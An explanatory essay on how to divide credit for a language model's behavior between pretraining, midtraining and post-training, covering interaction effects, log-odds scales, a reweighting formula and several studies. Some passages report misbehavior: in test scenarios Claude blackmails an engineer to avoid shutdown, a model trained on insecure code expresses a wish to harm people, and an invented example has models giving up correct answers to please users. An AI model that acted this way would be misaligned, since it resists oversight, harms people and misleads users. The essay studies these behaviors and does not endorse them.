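# Dividing credit for a language model's behavior between its training stages

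## What it means to say a behavior comes from a training stage

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers train such a model in stages. Each stage after the first starts from the network the previous one produced, and each uses different data or a different training signal. Anyone who wants to explain or change the finished model's behavior will have to ask which stage is responsible for it. For example, a chatbot's political slant might come from the web pages it first learned to predict or from the later training that made it a chatbot. Published answers disagree, and many attribute the slant "mostly" to one stage. Saying "mostly" requires choosing a quantity to compare, and the several candidates can give different answers for the same model.

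### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large corpus that includes web text, code and scientific papers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and whose data and intermediate versions are all public. Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller amount of selected data. For Olmo 3, this meant 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, followed by further training on long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term "midtraining" has no standard definition. The model that results from these stages is called the base model.

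A base model continues text. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives two versions of a small model the same message, in which the writer feels overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base version continues the message instead of answering it, since nothing in its training marked it as one side of a conversation. Base models can still give advice with a suitable prompt. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model already works as a rudimentary assistant when the input looks like a dialogue with one. Askell and colleagues created such an input in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request.

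Post-training is the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply requests with good responses, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those responses. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to favor the preferred one. Some methods do this through a reward model, a second network that learns to score responses as human raters would. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a checker or judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Preference training with a reward model usually works this way too, so the categories overlap. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the model already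 does at least occasionally, which is why *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, calls it "a sculptor, not a source".

Developers do not all keep to this order. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built a flagship model by first training five separate specialists with reinforcement learning, then merging them into one network, and doing supervised fine-tuning last. The line between midtraining and post-training is not sharp either. Both the Olmo and the K2 teams put instruction-following examples into midtraining, and K2's midtraining data even included records of agents at work in the chat format of the finished assistant. Moving such material between the two stages changes which stage gets the credit, perhaps without changing the finished model very much.

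### Turning a behavior into a number

The simplest measure is the behavior rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic use this measure to study blackmail by Claude, the company's assistant. The tests are fictional dilemmas in which, for example, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. In one comparison, extra training on documents about good conduct by AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

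Values are harder to count than acts of blackmail, but the procedure is similar. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses from a model to each of 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each response supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the issue. The tested model's score on a topic is the average of these probabilities. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 responses by hand and found 92% agreement.

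A second approach is to read the model's probabilities directly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the logarithm of that probability is the continuation's log-likelihood. One can compare two rival answers by subtracting the second's log-likelihood from the first's. If the two answers take up nearly all the probability, the difference is approximately the log-odds of the first, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the model gives that answer and the probability that it doesn't. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, scored geopolitical bias this way. They described an incident between two countries, asked which had acted more justifiably, and compared the probabilities of answers A and B. On their scale, zero is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for the favored country, and +3 about 20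 to 1.

Log-odds show changes that are barely visible in a rate, such as a rise from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. But they are informative only if the model answers in the expected form. One base model in Bladon and Bent's set, Mistral 7B, put only 0.04% of its probability on the two letters combined, so its score means little. Whichever measure is used, base models and assistants often get slightly different tests. Bhatia and colleagues added "Response:" to the questions they gave base models. Bladon and Bent gave only the chat models an extra sentence to discourage refusals, and ran a separate check that this did not drive their result. Without such a check, a before-and-after difference may partly be due to the change in the test.

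### Two stages and four models

Even if the measurement is sound, following one model through its training cannot separate the effect of the current stage from effects inherited from earlier ones, because each stage starts from what the last one produced. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem for stages within post-training and addresses it by taking the same base models along five different paths. The equivalent for pretraining and post-training is to train four models, combining each of two versions of pretraining with each of two versions of post-training.

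Take an invented example, in which the behavior is giving up a correct answer when the user objects. One pretraining corpus is ordinary, and the other contains many extra dialogues in which people back down. One post-training run is ordinary, and the other rewards agreement with the user. The behavior rates are these:

| | Ordinary post-training | Altered post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 1% | 16.9% |
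| Altered pretraining | 10% | 69.1% |

Write $Y_{ij}$ for the rate in a cell, where $i$ is 0 for ordinary and 1 for altered pretraining, and $j$ does the same for post-training. So $Y_{00}$ is 1%, $Y_{10}$ is 10%, $Y_{01}$ is 16.9% and $Y_{11}$ is 69.1%. The two stages are additive if each changes the rate by the same amount whatever the other stage was, which is to say if

$$Y_{11} - Y_{01} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}.$$

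The interaction is the amount by which this equation fails:

$$I = (Y_{11} - Y_{01}) - (Y_{10} - Y_{00}).$$

In the example, altering the corpus adds 9 percentage points under ordinary post-training and 52.2 points under altered post-training. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 43.2 points. The result is the same when calculated from the effects of altering post-training, which adds 15.9 points on the ordinary corpus and 59.1 on the altered one.

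The rate of the behavior rises 68.1 points from the first model to the fourth. Changing only pretraining raises it 9 points, and changing only post-training raises it 15.9. If these effects simply added, the fourth model would show the behavior on 1 + 9 + 15.9 = 25.9% of prompts, and pretraining would get 36% of the credit for the 24.9-point rise and post-training 64%. But the remaining 43.2 points of the actual rise appear only when both stages change, and the four rates alone provide no basis for assigning those points to one stage rather than the other.

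All of these figures are relative to a comparison condition, which is whatever replaces the stage in question. Here it was the ordinary version of each stage. It could also be no training at all, but a network with no pretraining would mostly produce gibberish, and it is unclear what its rate of giving in to users would mean. Skipping post-training is more practical, and a public base model and its chat version already provide two of the four cells in a table. The other two need a second pretraining run, which is expensive.

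### Claims that one stage does most of the work

People have made strong claims anyway, usually because the answer affects a practical decision, such as where to focus safety work. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten open reward models and found that their values differed according to the base model underneath. The differences persisted when they varied the source and quantity of preference data. They conclude that developers should work on safety during pretraining as well. Bhatia and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning "the dominant driver of value alignment" and draw lessons for choosing post-training data and methods. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Bhatia and colleagues state in a footnote that they leave pretraining out. They are comparing supervised fine-tuning with preference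 optimization, not post-training with pretraining.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does make the larger comparison. It had published a scenario in which AI systems turn against people, and some readers worried that such stories would teach future models to do the same. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the group replies that pretraining is "a minority influence over the overall alignment of the model". Its main evidence is that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained rather than like a robot from a film. The group also expects post-training to matter more as its share of computing grows, but admits that it knows of no formal argument linking a share of computing to a share of values. Without such an argument, shares of effort are easy to calculate but don't show how much each stage shaped a model's values.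 For example, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for all of the base-model training of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and about 9 for post-training, which is 84% and 16% of the training time.

People also ask which training stage a behavior comes from in order to assign blame. Bladon and Bent compared seven base models with their chat versions and concluded that geopolitical bias "originates in post-training". Their clearest case is Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose favorability toward China rose from −0.15 in the base model, statistically indistinguishable from neutral, to +2.91 in the chat model. They use the result to call for more oversight of what companies do after pretraining. Their conclusion depends heavily on Qwen, the only one of the four Chinese-made chat models that clearly favors China. They also concede that base models may have biases their test doesn't reveal.

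In a post on X, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced Claude 4's blackmail to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" and said its post-training had made the behavior neither worse nor better. The technical account by Kutasov and colleagues implicates both stages. Their favored explanation is that the safety training had gaps, because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat without tool use, and that in unfamiliar settings the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. The remedies that worked don't show which stage was at fault, since a remedy can work at a stage where the fault did not begin. Training the base model on fictional stories about well-behaved AI reduced the misbehavior, and so did training on chat transcripts in which the assistant advises a user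 on an ethical dilemma.

The Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that pretraining "does more alignment work than the standard post-training picture suggests", because human text is full of norms that a model has to absorb in order to predict the text, and post-training then selects among what is already there. If so, we should expect language models to be partly aligned by default. The essay acknowledges that this view can look unfalsifiable and names some evidence that would count against it, such as an agent trained without human-generated content that post-training could align just as easily as a language model. In effect, the essay proposes such an agent as a comparison condition, though a very demanding one.

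### Several questions under one phrase

The question "How much comes from pretraining?" can mean at least five things. The easiest to investigate is what changed during a stage, because that only requires measuring the model before and after. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports such measurements for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using 43,960 queries that each set two values against each other. Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning on instructions and fell during DPO, and reinforcement learning changed the ranking of values very little.

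One can also ask how much of the behavior would be missing without the stage, or how much the stage could produce alone. The answers differ widely in the invented example, where removing the altered corpus from the fourth model lowers the rate by 52.2 points and adding it to the first model raises the rate by 9. Neither figure has to match the change seen during pretraining, because a corpus could leave the base model's test results unchanged and still affect how that model responds to later training.

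A fourth question is what explains the differences among models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) collected 106 models and, for each of ten value dimensions, fitted a regression with the model's size, family and type (base or chat) as predictors. Researchers can also build a collection by training several base models on each other's fine-tuning data. Either way, the answer depends on which models are in the collection. If they all had identical post-training, post-training would explain none of the differences among them, even if it had a large effect on each model.

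The last question is about what the network computes. Researchers can look for internal patterns that correspond to a concept and check whether they were present before post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for moral concepts, using matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and concludes that the structure emerges in pretraining and that post-training selectively rewires it. Such a finding is evidence about where the internal structure came from, but it doesn't provide a behavior rate for any of the four cells.

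## Pretraining supplies concepts and post-training selects among them

On a common account, a language model learns during pretraining how many different people and characters write, and post-training makes some of those ways of responding more probable and others less. This account has a mathematical form in which each stage contributes a term to a sum. If real training followed that form, there would be a basis for assigning each stage a percentage of the credit for a behavior, even though such a split may seem odd when one stage provides the options and the other selects among them.

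### Characters and evidence

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic give the fullest statement of the account, which they call the persona selection model. A persona is a character that the network can simulate, such as a real person, a figure in a novel or a fictional robot. Predicting text by and about such characters requires modeling them, so the network comes out of pretraining with a probability distribution over personas. Under this distribution, the "Assistant" who answers the user in a dialogue might be helpful, rude or manipulative, among many other possibilities. Post-training examples then work as evidence about the Assistant. When developers train the network to give response $y$ to input $x$, hypotheses under which the Assistant would have said $y$ become more probable and the others less probable. The result is still a distribution, so the course of a conversation can bring out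 a different version of the Assistant.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. For two hypotheses about the Assistant, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and post-training data $D$, it gives

$$\log\frac{P(h_1\mid D)}{P(h_2\mid D)}=\log\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}+\log\frac{P(D\mid h_1)}{P(D\mid h_2)}.$$

The first term on the right comes from pretraining. The last term measures how much better $h_1$ predicts the post-training data than $h_2$ does. This term depends on the pretraining corpus as well as the post-training data, because the network learned from that corpus what each sort of character would say.

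The most striking evidence is that narrow training can have broad effects. A model trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also expressed a wish to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what kind of person would have written the training responses. If the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code does not have the broad effect, presumably because writing bad code on request is not a sign of malice.

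A commenter on Marks and colleagues' LessWrong post objected that they could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so a model that learned to write it and stayed friendly would also have fitted the theory. This objection concerns the first term of the equation, because carelessness is so much more common than malice that it takes strong evidence to outweigh the difference. A co-author replied that the training examples inserted vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, which careless programmers seldom do. The commenter didn't accept this but conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. Neither side had measured the two terms. Without those measurements, the persona selection model can at best predict the direction of a change, not the amounts needed to split credit by percentage.

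The Cosmos Institute's essay applies the same idea to values. It cites a March 2026 comparison of how well base and post-trained models predict human choices in strategic games. In games of several rounds, where people reciprocate and retaliate, the base models predicted better by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. The post-trained models predicted better in single-round games, where people play closer to textbook theory. These results are consistent with post-training narrowing a broad range of human behavior, but they don't establish that the narrower behavior was already in the base model.

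### The reweighting formula

Reinforcement learning makes it possible to put amounts on the picture. Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$, let $\pi(y)$ be the trained model's probability, and let $r(y)$ be the reward. Maximizing the average reward alone would push all the probability onto the highest-scoring responses, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the trained model's responses. It is zero if the two models agree and positive otherwise. With a positive number $\beta$ setting the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximize

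$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

To find the maximum, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y)=\beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y))+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective cancels the terms in $\pi_0$ and leaves

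$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which reaches its minimum of zero when they are the same. So the best possible model is $\pi^*$, which gives each response a final probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Now sort the responses into two classes, $A$ for those that show the behavior and $B$ for the rest, and suppose that all responses in a class earn the same reward, $r_A$ or $r_B$. Adding up the formula within each class and dividing one total by the other eliminates $Z$:

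$$\log\frac{P^*(A)}{P^*(B)}=\log\frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)}+\frac{r_A-r_B}{\beta}.$$

The final log-odds equal the starting log-odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward in place of the evidence.

### The same shift from two starting points

In the four-model example, models trained on the two corpora give up a correct answer 1% and 10% of the time before any reward for agreeing with the user. If the reward difference divided by $\beta$ is 3 in the altered post-training, the odds of giving up a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, for both corpora.

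| | Ordinary corpus | Altered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 1% | 10% |
| Starting log-odds | −4.60 | −2.20 |
| Log-odds after adding 3 | −1.60 | 0.80 |
| Final rate | 16.9% | 69.1% |
| Increase in percentage points | 15.9 | 59.1 |
| Final rate divided by starting rate | 16.9 | 6.9 |

The increases of 16 and 59 points differ because the same shift in log-odds changes the rate much less near 0% or 100% than near 50%. On the log-odds scale the two stages are additive, so the 43.2-point interaction disappears. When rates are compared as ratios, the interaction changes direction, because the altered post-training multiplies the rate by 16.9 on the ordinary corpus and by 6.9 on the altered one. Whether the two stages are additive therefore depends on the scale of measurement, even when everyone agrees on the rates.

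There is a good argument for preferring log-odds, because on that scale one number can describe the effect of post-training and be used to predict new results. For example, a third corpus that gave a starting rate of 3% should produce a final rate of about 38%. Predictions like this are needed because the four rates alone can't support the choice of log-odds. If altering either stage raises the rate regardless of the other stage, the scale can always be stretched to make the two-by-two table additive, so a perfect fit to those four rates is not evidence for log-odds.

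People affected by the behavior have an equally good reason to prefer rates. In a million conversations where a user objects to a correct answer, the altered post-training makes the model surrender about 159,000 more times with one corpus and 591,000 more times with the other. A developer deciding whether to combine that second corpus with that post-training needs those figures, because the shift in log-odds is the same for both corpora. The total change of 5.4 in log-odds splits exactly into 2.4 for the corpus and 3 for the post-training, but the number of surrenders can't be divided between them in the same way.

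Real measurements may not be additive in log-odds either. Responses in a class rarely all earn the same reward, and when their rewards differ, the probability of the class grows in proportion to the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's responses in that class. If raters reward giving in politely more than giving in grudgingly, a corpus that makes politeness more common will also make the shift larger. Averaging over prompts can also break additivity, because log-odds add within each prompt, while a behavior rate is an average over prompts. Suppose the 10% model always gave in on a tenth of the prompts and never on the others. Adding 3 to the log-odds on each prompt would then leave its rate at 10%.

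Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of their base models' values, so the reward itself may depend on pretraining. If a developer builds the reward model from the same base model as the assistant, changing the pretraining corpus changes both terms of the sum.

### Adding the log-probabilities of real models

Some researchers have used the addition as a working method. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, wanted to test the intuition that knowledge comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly filters it. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, starts from the difference between a chat model's log-probabilities and those of its own base model. They add this difference to the log-probabilities of a base model of another size. With Meta's Llama 2 models, for example, they computed

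$$\log\pi_{\text{new}}=\log\pi_{\text{base 70B}}+\left(\log\pi_{\text{chat 7B}}-\log\pi_{\text{base 7B}}\right)+\text{constant}$$

and sampled text from the result, one token at a time. In their illustration, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model answers with a place but has the wrong city, while the large base model has the facts right but doesn't stick to the question. The combination gives the correct city.

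The experiment used three families of models, with 256 everyday prompts and 256 harder factual ones, and GPT-4 scored the answers. Combining a large base model with the difference fine-tuning made to a small model produced nearly 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that the real large chat model showed over the small one. The opposite combination, a small base model with the difference from a large chat model, mostly improved helpfulness. If fine-tuning added the same difference at both sizes, the first combination should have matched the large chat model, apart from errors due to working token by token. Treating fine-tuning as an added difference is therefore a useful approximation here, but the scoring was rough, since GPT-4 and human raters agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. The experiment also varied the size of the models, not the corpus,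 and a larger model may differ from a smaller one in more than the facts it has learned.

Moving the difference from one model to a new base model tests whether post-training merely selected among the base model's responses, because the result could be bad. Finding a reward that fits a single pair of models is no evidence of such selection, because one can always define a reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, that makes the formula exactly true. Christian and colleagues even calculated the implicit reward that would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, although neither model came from the other.

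*Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) restates Mitchell and colleagues' method as an optimization problem in which a different pretrained model replaces the original in the KL penalty. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use the difference as a training signal. Reinforcement learning had raised a small model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, from 28.5% to 51.3%. They rewarded three other models for responses that this training had made more probable in the small one. The three models' accuracy rose from 48.3% to 58.3%, from 72.5% to 77.6% and from 56.7% to 63.1%. Training the third model to imitate the small one directly instead lowered its accuracy to about 50%.

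These gains of 10.0, 5.1 and 6.4 points correspond to increases of about 0.40, 0.27 and 0.27 in the log-odds of the average accuracy. One shouldn't expect equal increases, because Feng and colleagues adjusted the weight of the penalty during training. They had to, since comparing two versions of a model gives only the reward divided by $\beta$, not either quantity separately. The experiment shows that what reinforcement learning did to one model can help several others, but not that it adds a fixed amount to each.

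### What selection cannot reach

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero however high its reward. Language models almost never assign exactly zero, but in practice a tiny probability can have the same effect. A typical run in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had 200 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, or about 1.6 million responses. A kind of response with a probability of one in a billion would probably never appear in such a run, so training couldn't make it more likely. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because developers supply the responses. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can teach something new in this way, such as Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, which no character in the corpus knew.

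Real training may not reach the formula's optimum, either, because it stops after a limited number of steps and the network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. Some developers also leave out the penalty. In Cheng and colleagues' theoretical model, an extremely small penalty makes the trained model keep the starting model's relative preferences among the successful strategies, but with no penalty, it collapses onto the successful strategies that were most probable at the start. Even within the formula, shrinking $\beta$ can reduce the corpus's effect on behavior. If giving in to the user earned the higher reward, a small enough $\beta$ would bring both the 1% model and the 10% model close to 100%, despite their different corpora.

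Marks and colleagues think the claim that fine-tuning only conditions the pretrained distribution on new evidence is probably too strong. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user flips a coin to choose between two tasks, a probability exercise and a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. Learning only what the Assistant is like would not make a coin flip in the user's message more likely to match the Assistant's preferences, so post-training had changed predictions beyond the Assistant's own turns.

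### Eliciting an ability or creating one

The same issue arises for reasoning, where researchers have long disputed whether reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the base model already has or can also create new ones. In principle it can create them, since networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go from reinforcement learning alone. For language models, Marks and colleagues cite evidence for both views. In one experiment, models struggled to learn encryption schemes rare in their pretraining data. In another, small pretrained models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

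A common test uses Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If reinforcement learning raises Pass@1 but the base model matches or beats the trained one when each gets a thousand attempts, the training probably made existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on 48,000 mathematics problems and usually found that Pass@1 rose and Pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a planning task at which the starting model rarely succeeded, the Qwen model's Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

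A higher Pass@1024 can come from reweighting existing strategies as well as from a new ability. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. It has about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the success rate to one in 1,000, an increase of only 2.3 in log-odds, the chance becomes 64%. Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that changing the frequency of existing strategies can raise or lower Pass@N, so Pass@N can't be used to determine whether a strategy is new.

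The researchers also compared the strategies in 16 responses from the Qwen model before training with those in 16 responses after it, on each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as one would expect from selection. Yet 12.7% of the responses after training used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier responses to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 earlier responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later ones used binary search. Sixteen samples are too few to show that the earlier model lacked a strategy, because a strategy it uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 about 44% of the time. The finding rules out the idea that training only amplifies the most common strategies, but it leaves open whether the rarer ones were available all along.

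In Cheng and colleagues' results, the same mathematics data moved the Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics, and no change of scale can remove that difference in sign.

### Following chess moves through training

Ordinary language allows too many possible responses to list the probability of each. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided this by using chess, where each position has a short list of legal moves and a puzzle has one best move. They pretrained networks with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games, then fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a network only if every move in its solution was correct. To get the probability of each move after fine-tuning,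 they averaged over 128 sampled lines of reasoning per puzzle.

They first tested whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the earlier model's preferences. Uniform sharpening would raise every move's probability to the same power $\alpha > 1$, then rescale the results to sum to 1. In a 50-million-parameter model, the best-fitting $\alpha$ rose from 1.05 after 50 steps to 1.35 after 750, so reinforcement learning did sharpen preferences somewhat on average. But the best fit at 750 steps accounted for only 17% of the difference between the distributions before and after reinforcement learning, and the best $\alpha$ varied widely between positions. The preceding stage, supervised fine-tuning, had tended to flatten the pretrained preferences, with an $\alpha$ of 0.57.

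The effect of reinforcement learning depended on the puzzle's difficulty. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves already among the model's top three. On hard ones, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move the model already favored. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move and almost none on the right one. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, and reinforcement learning then gradually made the right move the most probable.

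Shen and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen, but it is weaker evidence against selection in general. Uniform sharpening is the special case of the reweighting formula in which the reward rises in step with the logarithm of the starting probability, and there is no reason to expect a reward for correct moves to do that. Reinforcement learning also doesn't need to invent a move that already has a 4% probability, since adding 3 to the move's log-odds raises it to 46%. In the hard puzzle, the right move became the most probable one during reinforcement learning only after fine-tuning had ended the pretrained model's near-certainty, so it would be misleading to credit the last stage with the discovery.

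The study also tested 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning to measure how pretraining affects the gains from reinforcement learning. Models that were better at predicting human games after pretraining also solved more puzzles after reinforcement learning, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.99. Models pretrained on more games gained more accuracy from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, with a correlation of 0.84. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model of about a billion parameters that was trained on mathematics.

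They used these relationships to estimate the best split of a computing budget. Reinforcement learning's share was about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. Like the shares of training time for Olmo 3, these percentages describe the resources used in each stage and don't show how much of the finished model's skill came from it.

The larger gains after longer pretraining may reflect an interaction between the stages, or they may arise partly or wholly because Shen and colleagues measured accuracy as a rate. In the four-model example, a constant shift in log-odds also produces a larger gain in the rate from the higher starting point. To find out how much of the pattern is due to the scale, researchers would have to fit the same runs in log-odds, problem by problem.

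## Measuring the change during a stage, and the effect of removing it

The commonest way to measure a stage's contribution is to test the model before and after the stage and credit the stage with the difference. This takes no extra training, only copies of the model saved along the way, known as checkpoints. If $B_0$ is the behavior rate at the start and $B_k$ is the rate after stage $k$, then stage $k$ gets $B_k-B_{k-1}$. For three stages,

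$$(B_1-B_0)+(B_2-B_1)+(B_3-B_2)=B_3-B_0.$$

Each intermediate rate is added once and subtracted once, so the contributions always add up to the total change. Because this is true of any sequence of numbers, it is no evidence that the stages contributed separately.

In the four-model example, the division of credit depends on which change comes first. Suppose ordinary post-training doesn't change the rate of giving in, so the two base models also have rates of 1% and 10%. Changing the corpus and then the post-training raises the rate from 1% to 10% to 69.1%, which gives pretraining 9 points (13% of the rise) and post-training 59.1 (87%). Changing the post-training first would raise it from 1% to 16.9% to 69.1%, which gives post-training 15.9 points (23%) and pretraining 52.2 (77%). Both divisions add up to 68.1 points, but they differ because the 43.2-point interaction goes to whichever change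 comes second. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, but a before-and-after measurement follows the actual order of training, so post-training gets the whole interaction because it comes second.

Measuring the change during each stage works well for the narrower question of when a problem appeared, because a developer can answer it without knowing what made the change possible.

### Changes in values during post-training

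Bhatia and colleagues apply the method carefully in their study of political and moral stances. Their "drift magnitude" is the average probability of a stance at the end of a training phase minus its probability at the start. "Drift time" is the fraction of the phase's training steps that pass before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest point. They fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on either WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses.

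Training on WildChat raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the model reached that level within the first 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes match the data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples that the researchers sampled were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

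The next stage was preference optimization, with three methods: proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is reinforcement learning with a reward model; DPO; and SimPO, which resembles DPO but doesn't compare the model with its starting point. On UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, none of the three changed the probability of any stance on abortion by more than 0.13. But SimPO raised support on the topic of climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised it on immigration, so Bhatia and colleagues' summary of the drift at this stage as "minimal to no" is a little too strong.

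They then asked why the drift was usually small, and found that the preferred and rejected responses in the popular datasets differ mostly in style and seldom in the values they express. They built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one response for a position and one against. On immigration, when the supportive response was preferred, DPO produced a drift of 0.53 toward support, SimPO 0.15 and PPO about zero. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because supervised fine-tuning had left that stance with a low probability. The small changes in the first experiment were therefore due more to the datasets than to any limit on what preference optimization can do, and how far DPO could move the model depended on the supervised fine-tuning before it. "Dominant driver" fairly describes supervised fine-tuning in the pipelines they tested, but not in general.

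### Coding agents before and after post-training

A before-and-after comparison also needs a test that both models can take. This requirement is especially hard to meet for coding agents, which work over many steps, running commands and reading the results. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix by exploring the code, editing it and running tests. Base models can't reliably follow the usual chat instructions, so the researchers presented each task as a log for the model to continue. They began the log with three steps from another model's attempt, and gave a hint if the base model submitted without editing anything or kept repeating itself.

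| | Base model | Post-trained model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2% | 49.4% | +15.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7% | 74.0% | +36.3 |

Post-training's apparent share of the final score, 31% for the Qwen model and 49% for MiMo, depends on how the base models were tested. The base models were given the log format and the opening steps, while the post-trained models took the test in its original form, so Qin and colleagues call the comparison "descriptive." On a sample of 100 tasks, the Qwen base model solved 33% when the log combined Markdown and XML, two common text formats, and 4.3% when everything had to be in JSON, a stricter format. If the JSON score were the starting point, nearly all the credit would go to post-training.

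The post-trained model's score is uncertain too. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gives a publicly reported score of 69.2% for the post-trained Qwen model on the same benchmark, about 20 points higher than Qin and colleagues measured with SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents. So the gain from post-training could be 15 points or 35 for the same two networks.

The records of what the agents did are more informative than the totals. After a failed test, the post-trained Qwen model made a valid new edit in 64% of cases, compared with 32% for the base model. The share of MiMo's attempts that ended with no change to the code fell from 35% to 2% after post-training. Qin and colleagues infer that base models can already do several parts of the workflow and that post-trained models do them more reliably, which fits the view of post-training as selection.

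Some of those parts may come from midtraining. In the researchers' experimental model, the share of problems solved rose from 10.2% to 27.3% during a stage of base-model training that introduced records of agents at work. That stage also quadrupled the length of text the model trained on, so a before-and-after test cannot attribute the gain to either change alone.

### Preparation that shows only later

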